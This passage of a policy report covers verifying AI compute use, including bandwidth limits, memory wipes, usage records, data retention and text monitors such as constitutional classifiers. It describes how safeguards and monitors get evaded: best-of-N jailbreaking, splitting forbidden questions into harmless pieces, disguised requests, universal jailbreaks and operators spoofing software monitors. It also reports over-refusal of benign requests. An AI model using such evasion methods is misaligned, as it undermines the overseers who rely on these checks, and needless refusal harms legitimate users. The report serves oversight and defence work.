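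The front-end network is fast enough to carry gradients, so it also needs a limit. Suppose the limit is 10 megabytes a second for each rack, which is several times what a rack serving text needs. An update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, is 10^12 bytes and would take 10^12 / 10^7 = 100,000 seconds to send, or about 28 hours. Ordinary training exchanges an update at every step, perhaps every 10 seconds, so it would run about 10,000 times slower.

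That figure assumes ordinary training. Some training methods exchange much less data, which narrows the gap between training and inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried one on their four chips. It cut the traffic between nodes from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the remaining bursts were still easy to detect because they reached at least 150 megabytes a second and the alert level was 1 megabyte a second.

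Nobody has good evidence of how much a hard limit would slow such methods at the frontier. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention a 100-fold slowdown as an example of what a reasonable limit might do. A rough extrapolation from Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-weight model trained with compressed and infrequent updates, suggests a slowdown of only about tenfold for a trillion-weight model at 10 megabytes a second. Covenant-72B's developers trained about 20 copies in parallel, whereas a frontier data centre would need thousands. The method may work worse at that scale, but it may also improve.

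Whether limits slow training tenfold or a thousandfold matters because some chips will be unmonitored. The AI Futures Project thinks an agreement might keep these to 0.1% of the world's computing power, at the optimistic end of its range. If limits slow training on the other 99.9% a thousandfold, the monitored chips can contribute about as much to a forbidden training run as the hidden ones, so a tighter limit would achieve little. If limits slow it only tenfold, the monitored chips can contribute about 100 times as much as the hidden ones.

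Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that installing simple bandwidth monitors and limiters would take a couple of person-weeks and no new hardware. But their prototype is software that runs on the operator's machines, and they call it trivially spoofable because the operator controls both the measurement and the report. A verifier that doesn't trust the operator would want the limit in a separate device. Amodo Design, the company that hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment, has built a prototype of such a device.

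Some legitimate work comes close to the proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second or exceeds it. In the four-chip test, image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, and loading a model onto the chips went over the limit. To handle loading, Sarbakysh and Moskvin would let the verifier check the weights on a trusted server before they enter the cluster. A traffic limit also wouldn't prevent training small enough to fit inside one rack. Nor can it distinguish one model's inference from another's, so it wouldn't help enforce a rule that only approved models may run.

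### Erasing memory

When a training method exchanges little data, each rack works alone for longer and so has to hold more in memory between exchanges. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, which store the weight, its gradient, and running averages used to compute the next update. That comes to 16 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. Inference needs only one or two bytes per weight, plus the caches for current conversations.

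A memory wipe takes advantage of this. At set intervals the operator erases everything in a rack and reloads approved weights through a channel that the verifier has checked. Honest inference loses its caches and some time, while covert training loses all progress since the last wipe, except what the operator saved elsewhere and can bring back through the restricted link. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack can take in at most 864 gigabytes a day, which is less than a single full update for the trillion-weight model. If the rack is wiped every hour, it can take in at most 36 gigabytes between wipes. Combining wipes with the restricted link is much stronger than using either alone, because a cheating operator would need a training method that communicates little and never moves far from the approved weights.

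The verifier also needs proof that the wipe happened. It can fill the memory with random data and ask for all of it back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a rack that returns every byte correctly had no room to keep anything else.

In the first test, Amodo Design took about 24 hours to wipe one rack and apparently left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. At that speed, a rack wiped daily would have no time left to serve customers. One suggested improvement is to keep solid-state drives out of the racks, which might cut the time to about 43 minutes. A daily wipe would then take up 3% of a rack's working time.

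Even that may be too slow. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an analysis posted on the AI Alignment Forum, at least one of three measures would be necessary for confidence that inference-only checks substantially slow training with today's algorithms. The measures are wipes every few minutes, proof that accounts for more than 95% of a cluster's computation or memory, and re-running outputs so strictly that less than 0.01% of the channel's capacity remains for hidden messages. No known prototype meets any of these thresholds, according to the analysis.

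### The dispute over inference-only clusters

Supporters want these tools because the alternative is more drastic. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, since the technical tools are not ready. Tools that could confirm inference would let the data centres run again. Customers would keep their services and operators would keep their income while training stopped, so governments would give up less by signing.

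Checking that only inference took place is also easier than verifying limited training, which requires a verifier to establish how much training took place and whether it stayed within the agreed restrictions. Plan A leaves the verification of limited training to a second stage.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting all or most technical and political bets on the first stage. Her complaint is about how people who work on verification divide their effort. She does not regard inference-only checks as useless or propose going straight to verifying training, which she thinks is arguably more demanding. Plan A's defenders can answer that their plan already includes verified training, but the tools for that second stage will not exist when governments want them if nearly everyone works on the first.

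Another reason to take the warning seriously is that the boundary between inference and training is moving. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning and its skill as an agent, the model attempts a task many times, which is inference, and then learns from the best attempts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that this method combines a large amount of inference with a small amount of conventional training, and they leave open whether traffic limits would stop it. A cluster could pass every test above and still do most of the computation needed to develop a new model.

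*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* objects more broadly that checking only a coarse property, such as the split between training and inference, will probably not be enough against covert development or deployment. It favours hashed records of traffic that the verifier can test by re-running the work.

Tom Davidson, a critic of Plan A, is more concerned about what happens if the agreement fails. Larsen (2026), in a list of open questions about the plan, calls his objection "dry tinder". The world would keep accumulating chips that the rules bar from the most dangerous research, and if the rules broke down, the chips' owners could quickly redirect them. This concern applies to inference-only data centres, because an operator that left the agreement would only have to reconnect the cables. Larsen suggests studying a version of the plan that restricts the amount of computing power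 itself, and expects it to be easier to enforce. This version would lose some of the benefit of inference-only clusters, because fewer chips would be available to serve customers.

Inference-only checks therefore suit a temporary halt to large-scale pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They are less suitable for a long agreement, because distributed methods and reinforcement learning could, over the years, blur the distinction between inference and training that the checks rely on.

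### What outside signals give away

Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe bandwidth limits as preserving privacy because reports of traffic volume contain no personal data, but they add that the reports could leak some information about the models. If power recordings let a monitor tell when a chip is reading prompts, generating text or idling, a competitor who obtains them could use them to estimate how busy the operator is.

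Customers lose privacy when the measurements are fine enough to separate one conversation from another. Chatbots often send each token, or small group of tokens, as soon as the model has generated it. Encryption hides the text but usually not its length. If every packet carries 100 bytes of overhead, packets of 103, 108 and 104 bytes contain three, eight and four characters of text. The time between packets shows how fast the model generated the text. An observer can collect the same measurements from many conversations on known topics, train a classifier on them, and use it to guess the topic of a stranger's conversation without decrypting it. A guess that someone is asking about a medical condition or a political protest can harm that person even if the observer never sees the exact words.

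Operators can pad packets to a standard size, which adds traffic, or send tokens in larger groups, which delays the response. The verifier can also collect less data, because a check on training needs only the total volume that crosses a rack's link. The four-chip test averaged this volume over five minutes, and on a busy rack the total mixes the traffic of many conversations. Logging the size and time of every packet at the data centre's gateway would add little evidence about training and expose far more about customers. A rule that requires outside signals should therefore also specify how coarse they must be and how long the verifier may keep them.

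## Usage records: accounts, token counts and how long they are kept

Power and traffic measurements can show that chips are running inference, but not which customers are using them or how much each one uses. Operators already record this because they charge by the token. A monitor checking rules about who uses a model and how much can therefore start with those records, without reading any conversations.

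### The fields of a usage record

Anthropic's *Get Messages Usage Report* documents a report that customers can request about their own use. The company now directs new users to a later version, but the fields are typical. The published example covers one day:

| Field | Value in the example | Use to a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Account, access key, workspace | Three identifiers | Assigns the use to a customer |
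| Model | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gives the name of the model, and so its size if the regulator knows it |
| Region of inference | Global | Shows any geographic limit on processing |
| Period | 1 to 2 August 2025 | Allows totals by day, hour or minute |
| New input tokens | 1,500 | Counts text the model had to process |
| Input tokens read from the cache | 200 | Counts text the model had already processed |
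| Output tokens | 500 | Counts text the model generated |
| Web searches | 10 | Shows the use of one tool |

The report combines all requests within a period, and the shortest period is a minute, so a customer that sends 600 requests in one second looks the same as one that sends ten a second for a minute. The report also has no separate figure for reasoning tokens, although Anthropic returns one with each response. OpenAI's *Usage* documents a similar report that also counts requests. OpenAI's report can list some traffic from the company's agent service separately, but it puts everything without a known source under "unlabeled".

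The region field gives limited information about location. Anthropic's customers can choose only "us" or "global", and Ansari points out that such fields record where an operator admitted and routed a request, not which chip processed it. They also don't show where the customer is.

To estimate the number of operations in the example, a monitor adds the 1,500 new input tokens to the 500 output tokens. At two operations per weight per token, a model with 100 billion weights would need about 4 × 10^14 operations to process these 2,000 tokens.

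That approximation leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with the earlier ones. In a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token, a token 200,000 tokens into a conversation needs about 4 × 80 × 8,192 × 200,000 = 5 × 10^11 operations for attention, compared with 2 × 10^11 for the weights. A monitor that used the approximation would count less than a third of that token's computation. Anthropic's report separates requests with more than 200,000 tokens of context from shorter ones, which is too coarse to correct the error. A regulator could avoid the problem by setting the cap in tokens, or could require operators to record the length of each request.

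### Rules that records can enforce alone

If usage records are accurate, they are enough to enforce caps, reporting duties, rate limits and, with identity checks, customer bans.

To enforce a cap or a reporting duty, the monitor adds up each customer's use over the period, and it can act before a breach. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud providers would track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the legal threshold.

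A rate limit stops a customer from exceeding a set rate of use. Operators already use these limits to share out capacity and prevent abuse. Ansari found in documents from May 2026 that Anthropic allowed customers in its lowest tier 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, and those in its highest numbered tier 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens a minute.

The monthly cap in the earlier example was 10^22 operations, or 5 × 10^10 tokens on a model with 100 billion weights. Under these rate limits, counting input only, a customer in the lowest tier can use at most 1.3 × 10^9 tokens in a 30-day month and would need 39 accounts to exceed the cap. A customer in the highest tier can use 4.3 × 10^11 tokens, more than eight times the cap. A regulator could enforce the cap with only a rate limit of about 1.2 million tokens a minute, but that would also block a customer that needed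 5 million tokens a minute for one busy hour and almost nothing for the rest of the month. A running total is fairer to customers with uneven demand, although someone has to act when it reaches the cap.

Records can't enforce the other rules on their own, because they don't show what the text said or prove which model produced it.

### Finding out who the customer is

To enforce a ban on a customer, an operator must connect each account to a real person or company. Heim and colleagues found that cloud providers already collect much of the information needed for this: legal names, identity documents, bank and tax details, network addresses, time zones and device language. Customers can falsify a lot of it. For the few customers that rent enough chips to train a frontier model, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banking, which can include commissioning an intelligence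 report on a company's ultimate owners.

A service that sells inference has too many customers for that, and software sends many of their requests automatically. Ansari distinguishes these services' account checks from the full identity checks that banking regulators demand. OpenAI, for example, assigns customers to usage tiers partly by how much they have paid, with thresholds from $5 to $1,000. A payment shows that someone has a working card, but not who owns the company behind it. Anthropic collects identity documents and biometric data only in certain circumstances. A regulator could reserve stricter checks for customers above a set volume, but that would give customers a reason to split their use among small accounts.

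Resellers can send Anthropic profiles of the users who reach its model through their products. These profiles contain no prompts or outputs. Anthropic keeps each profile until the reseller deletes it, according to its *API and data retention*. A regulator that relied on these profiles would have to forbid early deletion, or a reseller could remove the evidence that it had served a banned user.

### What a cloud provider can tell about rented chips

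Heim and colleagues use "workload classification" to mean a cloud provider's estimate of what kind of work its rented chips are doing, and "compute accounting" to mean its estimate of how much work they do.

The simplest way to classify a workload is to look at the customer's bill, since a customer that rents tens of thousands of chips with fast links between them is more likely than others to be training a large model. The provider can then look at how the chips behave. Heim and colleagues expected frontier training to produce regular traffic between chips, keep the chips steadily busy and exchange little data with the internet. A public inference service should look different, because demand rises and falls and customers' requests arrive from outside. In six interviews with Heim and colleagues, commercial providers said they often already collected this kind of data to improve their services.

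Heim and colleagues proposed that a provider record known jobs on each hardware configuration it rents out and use those records to set thresholds or train a classifier. The provider would then verify each large customer's identity, ask what the customer intends to run, and compare the answer with the classifier's result. If the classifier's result was uncertain, the provider would follow up with the customer.

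The evidence in 2024 was encouraging but limited. Classifiers trained on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at MIT reached 95% accuracy across ten types of AI model. Heim and colleagues warned that most such data came from jobs researchers had run themselves, on only a few hardware setups. They also thought a 5% error rate might be too high. If that rate applied equally to honest customers, a provider with 1,000 of them would wrongly report about 50.

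The early tests also did not show how the classifier would perform if customers tried to deceive it. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested disguised workloads. The tests on chips' electrical current described above provide some evidence about such disguises, and in one of them certain disguises sharply reduced detection. A cloud provider can use these methods to find customers that have misunderstood the rules, but should not rely on them to catch customers determined to evade them.

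Compute accounting is easier because the provider can at least calculate an upper limit. For the thousand chips in the earlier example, that limit was 2.6 × 10^24 operations a month. The true figure for inference may be far lower, because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If they average 5% of their peak speed, they complete only 1.3 × 10^23. Heim and colleagues suggest improving the estimate with counters built into the chips, or with measurements of memory traffic and power.

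They want providers to measure the rate of use as well as the total. This helps against a customer that moves a training run from one provider to the next, because each provider sees an unusually high rate even if the total it records stays below the threshold. It helps less with inference, because a customer can split the work among several providers at once and keep the rate low at each.

### How long operators keep the evidence

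Retention terms mostly cover text, and separate rules cover usage records. OpenAI treats account details, billing information and usage statistics as "system data" as long as they contain no customer content. Its zero data retention option removes content from the logs it uses to detect abuse. Under that option, OpenAI can still have a record that an account used a million tokens on Tuesday, even though it no longer has the text.

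By default, OpenAI keeps those logs for up to 30 days. They can include prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people.

Google's logging rules vary by model. For most of its own models, it logs prompts only if a classifier detects suspicious activity, and keeps them for up to 90 days. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default. Google also sells access to other companies' models, and it logs every prompt and response for those it designates as "Advanced AI," including Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra. Ansari's documents from May 2026 gave a retention limit of 60 days for this tier, but Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last modified on 30 July, sets it at 30.

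According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes text sent through its API within 30 days. If a classifier flags a conversation as a violation, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven. If it keeps both for the maximum time, nobody could check a disputed score against the conversation during the last five years.

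Anthropic has applied stricter retention terms to its most capable models since 9 June 2026. Its *Covered Models* lists the Mythos and Fable models and requires at least 30 days' retention on every platform that offers them.

| Service | Text kept | Period | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Approved customers can have content excluded |
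| Google, most of its own models | Prompts under investigation | Up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" from other companies | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Zero retention, if the model's developer approves it |
| Anthropic, most models | Prompts and responses | Deleted within 30 days | Zero retention by agreement; longer for flagged text |
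| Anthropic, Mythos and Fable | All prompts and responses | At least 30 days | Temporary zero retention for some customers |

Keeping records for "up to" a set period protects customers, but it doesn't guarantee that an investigator who arrives on day 20 will find anything. Of the terms in the table, only Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable set a minimum period. A regulator would need to set both a minimum, to preserve evidence, and a maximum, to protect privacy.

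The operator can enforce a retention rule automatically. If an organisation without data retention tries to use Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's system returns an error. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, likewise blocks the model until the customer turns on retention and agrees to share data with Anthropic.

### What zero retention removes

Even under a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic runs its real-time classifiers on all traffic and may keep flagged text for up to two years. It does not keep the rest, which looked innocent when it arrived, but an investigator may need that text to recognise a harmful project split into many requests.

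Suppose a customer asks about weaknesses in a company's software on 1 March. On 13 March, the customer asks how to keep remote access without alerting the company's security tools. If the operator keeps text for 30 days, a monitor can read the two requests together on 13 March. If the company discovers a break-in on 9 April, investigators will find only the second request, because the operator deleted the first on 31 March. With zero retention they will find neither, unless one of the requests was enough on its own for a classifier to flag it. The usage records will still show when the customer was active and how many tokens it used, but not what it asked.

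The operator can also no longer search old traffic with a better classifier or re-run a request to check that the records are accurate.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another reason for keeping text. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. As with repeated sampling, the chance of success grows with the number of attempts, so 300 independent attempts with a 1% chance each give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success. A monitor that can read all 300 requests can recognise the repetition.

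Many customers dislike such rules, often because they have promised their own clients confidentiality. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic said its policy could "pose real risks to our business success," especially if competitors did not follow. This supports a legal minimum, which would prevent customers from avoiding retention by switching to a competitor.

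OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a different approach in August. The company's new system for zero-retention customers, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions, whereas its existing checks looked at each interaction separately. The text stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. When the system detects a risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity but does not see the text.

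This works well if the suspect is an employee and the employer wants to cooperate. If the suspect is the customer itself, it can refuse to share the text with OpenAI. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer when it needs to investigate or prevent severe harm, but it must first notify the customer in writing, which would give a customer with something to hide time to stop.

Anthropic has moved partway in the same direction. Its current terms keep 30-day retention as the default, although CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* described the change as a reversal. Some customers can use Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications until they move to a new system that will let them keep the monitoring data in a cloud they control.

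### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's logging duty applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, and not to inference in general. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

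Even then, a company that serves a general-purpose model will not have to log every customer's tokens for a regulator. The duty depends on what the system is used for, so logs may be required when a bank uses a model to assess loans but not when a student uses the same model to write code.

American proposals focused on customers' identities. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The department had not finalized the rule by January 2025, when a new administration revoked Executive Order 14110, which was part of the proposal's legal basis. The proposal also rested on a 2021 order about foreign hackers, which the revocation did not affect.

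In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of restricted chips over a network. The export rule of November 2026, described above, addresses the same problem from the seller's side, but it does not require identity checks for everyone who buys inference.

### Two cases

In August 2025, the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The following month, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said that Microsoft had reviewed its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages, but had not looked at the customer's content. The review had found evidence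 supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

A single request to store a file would have looked like any other upload, but the account records connected a known customer to a large amount of storage in a particular place. The records did not show what the files contained. Journalists made the allegation of mass surveillance, and Microsoft used its records to check parts of it. The case is mainly about storage, so it is only indirect evidence of what usage records could show about inference.

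The second case involves inference directly. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's outputs. This technique, distillation, is legitimate when a company applies it to its own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors to use Claude this way. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

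That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which is not much for a business customer. If each exchange used 9,000 tokens on a model with 100 billion weights, the average account needed about 1.2 × 10^18 operations. Even if all of these took place in one month, the account would have used less than 1/8,000 of the cap in the earlier example. All the accounts together would have needed about 2.9 × 10^22 operations, nearly three times the cap.

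Anthropic connected the accounts through evidence such as network addresses, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, none of which shows up in a single request. Two accounts that pay with the same card may belong to one small company, but thousands that share cards and send similar traffic at the same times are probably controlled by the same party. Linking the accounts also showed that the identity checks had failed, since Anthropic does not offer Claude in China and the accounts had gained access anyway.

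The records alone would not have shown that the purpose was distillation, because a company that tests software can also send many coding requests on a schedule. Anthropic needed to look at the content of the requests. Anthropic also competes with the three developers it accused, and it holds the evidence. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three had responded publicly.

### Records that the operator writes

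In both cases the company investigated its customers, and it had little reason to falsify its own records. When the operator is the suspect, a verifier needs something to compare the operator's records with. Customers receive token counts with their responses, so a verifier could ask a sample of customers for their copies. It could also compare the total reported token count with the operator's income. If an operator reports 10^12 tokens at an average price of $5 per million, it should have earned about $5 million, so an income of $8 million would need an explanation.

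Neither comparison works for the operator's own use. When an AI company runs thousands of agents on its own research, no customer receives a response or pays a bill, and the work may not appear in the billing records. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider's record of chip-hours at least puts an upper limit on the work the company could have hidden. If it owns them, the verifier has to rely on outside signals.

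## Reading requests and outputs

Linking accounts exposed the distillation campaign, but Anthropic still had to look at the requests to learn what the accounts were doing. For a rule against helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, even detecting a violation requires reading the requests and outputs. There is too much text for staff to read, so operators use text monitors, which are usually much smaller than the model serving customers.

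### When the monitor reads

An operator can run a text monitor before the model answers, while it answers, once the answer is complete, or days later on stored conversations. A later check has more text but can prevent less. The delays below are rough estimates for an ordinary 8,000-token request and a 1,000-token answer generated at 50 tokens a second.

| Check | Added delay | Can it prevent harm? |
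|---|---|---|
| Request, before the answer | Up to half a second | Yes, if the request itself reveals the harm |
| Output, as it streams | About half a second at the start | Partly, because the customer keeps the text already sent |
| Finished exchange | About 20 seconds if the operator withholds the answer, otherwise none | Only if the operator withholds the answer |
| Stored conversations | None | No, but it can prevent a repeat |

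To check a request, a classifier with 10 billion weights needs 1.6 × 10^14 operations to read the prompt, which takes one chip about half a second at the speeds assumed earlier. The operator can hide most of the delay by starting the main model at the same time and holding back its first words until the classifier has produced its score.

For the streaming check, the operator holds each small batch of tokens until the monitor has scored it. With batches of 25 tokens, the customer waits half a second longer for the first words and then sees text at the usual speed. The software must stop the text promptly once the monitor flags it. When Anthropic's researchers paid outsiders to attack such a system, a software error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer, which made it seem that one participant had defeated the system completely (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025,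 *Constitutional Classifiers*). A leak of 128 tokens is about 100 words, which is long enough to contain the important part of a recipe.

Few people would accept a 20-second wait in a chat, so operators usually check the finished exchange after delivering the reply. With agents, nobody is watching the words appear, so the operator can hold a tool call until a monitor has checked it. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, warn that using a second large model to check every step of an agent's work is often too expensive and slow to be practical.

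Later review can draw on larger models, outside information and human investigators if the operator has kept the text, but it can be too slow to stop an agent in time. In August 2026, OpenAI said that when it monitors its own training runs and tests, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In that hour, an agent running at 50 tokens a second can generate 180,000 tokens.

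### The constitutional classifiers of 2025

Anthropic's system from early 2025 is a well-documented example of checking both the request and the streaming output. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. It allowed explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping to purify restricted chemicals. A language model wrote sample requests and answers for each item. The researchers added translations, paraphrases and known tricks for getting past safeguards, then trained two classifiers on the result. One classifier checked the request. The other estimated, after every token of the output, the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. The system stopped the answer as soon as that estimate passed a threshold.

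The researchers then offered 405 participants up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying, but nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. This prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version blocked over 95% of attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed for inference by 23.7%.

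That is roughly one extra chip for every four, and 3,800 extra refusals a day on a service that handles a million requests a day. These figures are for the later version, but the 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the stricter prototype, so the results do not show that any one system had both low overhead and proven resistance to attack.

### Harm that looks harmless piece by piece

The 2025 design read requests and outputs separately, so an attacker could break a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, or get an answer that made sense only to someone who had seen the request. To address this, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) introduced an *exchange classifier*, which reads the request together with the answer as the model generates it.

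They paid people to attack both designs and counted the methods that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Attackers found 13 such methods in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers (18.7 per million) and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier (8.8 per million). With only two successes against the new design, the true improvement could be much larger or smaller, but it makes sense that the exchange classifier did better.

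Disguising a request can also make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised the questions of a difficult science test in two such ways, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A text monitor that leads attackers to disguise their requests can therefore make the model less useful to them, even when the monitor misses the attack. The researchers were not much reassured, because the difference between the two results suggests that other disguises may reduce accuracy less.

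A harmful project can also extend over weeks. The threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools.

A simple calculation shows why an account's history helps a monitor. Suppose one account in 10,000 is used for a forbidden project, and such an account is 1.5 times as likely as any other to send a certain kind of request. One such request raises the probability that the account is harmful from 0.01% to 0.015%, which is still far too low to act on. Twenty of them, if they were independent, would multiply the odds by 1.5^20, or about 3,300, and raise the probability to 25%. The real gain is smaller because requests from one account are often related, as when an honest microbiology student asks twenty questions on the same topic. Even so, the monitor would have reason to look more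 closely at an account it would otherwise ignore.

Rereading an account's whole history at every request would take a lot of compute. If an account sends 300 ordinary requests of 9,000 tokens each, a monitor that rereads everything each time processes 406 million tokens, 150 times the length of the whole record. A monitor that carries forward a 500-token summary processes less than 3 million, but the summary may omit a detail that seemed unimportant at first and matters later.

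The operator must also be able to tell which requests belong together. Some requests to Astra carry no lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI's monitor for harmful actions by the model still reads them, but it can't link them into one task or automatically pause the conversation. Customers that serve many people through one account can use an optional field to identify the end user, which lets OpenAI restrict one person without cutting off the whole product. OpenAI also gives its monitors more context for accounts it considers high-risk, but a patient user who never raises suspicion may not receive this extra attention.

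Checking the history of one account does not help against a group that divides its work among many accounts. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats protecting individual requests and investigating coordinated campaigns as separate tasks. Investigating a campaign requires account records as well as the text of requests and outputs.

### Passing suspicious cases to a stronger model

More context makes monitoring more expensive. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the two classifiers it replaced. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, an operator can save money by screening everything with a cheap classifier and sending only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. The cheap classifier can flag too many exchanges, because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

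In the version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the stronger one and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. Average compute per exchange was therefore 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 of what the stronger classifier would use if it checked everything, and the first classifier accounted for 77% of that. Attackers found serious weaknesses at almost the same rate as before, five in 569,000 attempts.

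This arrangement, combined with newer models and more efficient software, used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. If the exchange classifier added about 36% to the compute used for inference (1.5 times the 2025 figure of 23.7%), the two-stage version would add about 7%. This estimate is rough because the monitors and the models they guarded had changed. A further version, in which the first stage reads activations, flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

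The saving comes with lower recall, because a breach that the first classifier misses never reaches the stronger one. If the first classifier catches 95% of breaches and the stronger one catches 90% of those it receives, the system catches 85.5%. Expert attackers working outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

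OpenAI screens by topic. For Astra, fast classifiers, some of which use activations, pick out messages about biology or cybersecurity. A slower model trained to reason about the company's policies then classifies the answer by type of threat and blocks it if the risk is high. A topic is easier to recognise than a bad intention, so this approach should let fewer breaches through at the first step. However, the slower model also has to check many conversations with biology students and network administrators.

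### Results for biological and cyber misuse in 2026

Most of the figures published in 2026 measure the combined effect of the model's own refusals and the monitors. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%, so part of the improvement may come from a stricter threshold rather than better judgment.

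SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a better idea of what the monitors contribute. SecureBio asked the newer model for help evading biosecurity screening. An early variant with the system's biological classifiers turned off rarely refused, while every variant with full production safeguards refused throughout the assessment. The classifiers were apparently blocking requests that the model itself had largely stopped refusing. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the task even without the classifiers. This was only one task, but it shows why an operator would want a monitor that does not depend on the model's training.

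Anthropic responds to an alert differently, by sending the request to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier detects a restricted biology task or a harmful output on Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 5, so an innocent researcher gets a weaker answer instead of none. The model's system card describes the same arrangement for cybersecurity, with Opus 4.8 as the substitute. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, as one would expect if the classifiers caught most of the test requests. But tests of ability don't show how well the classifiers cope with users who hide what they are doing.

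Cybersecurity is the harder subject because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. OpenAI measured how often Astra would write a proof-of-concept exploit, which a defender uses to confirm that a software flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% for vetted users in an access program called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI could not tell attackers from defenders by the text of their requests, so it relied on knowing who was asking.

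Both companies accept that they block legitimate work. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). With Fable 5.1, Anthropic relaxed its rules to allow some searching for vulnerabilities.

Alfano and colleagues, who work at the AI company Reflection AI, tested text monitors by themselves, set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of benign agent records. A monitor built on the model Kimi K3 caught 72.7% of the harmful passages in a test on cyber misuse. Their own probe did considerably better. They had an interest in the comparison, and language models supplied the labels used to score it. Still, the result suggests that a capable general-purpose model misses about a quarter of cyber misuse in agents' work, even with a false positive rate far too high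 for a large service.

These results are also for single passages or attempts, and a determined user makes many. In 2025, AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* reported that OpenAI's monitor for that product scored 84% on a test set. It expressed doubt that OpenAI could stop users from persistently getting around the safeguards, or that banning them would work. If 16% of disguised attempts passed, a user making ten independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, so the operator has to notice failed attempts and act before the tenth.

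### Reasoning text and tool calls

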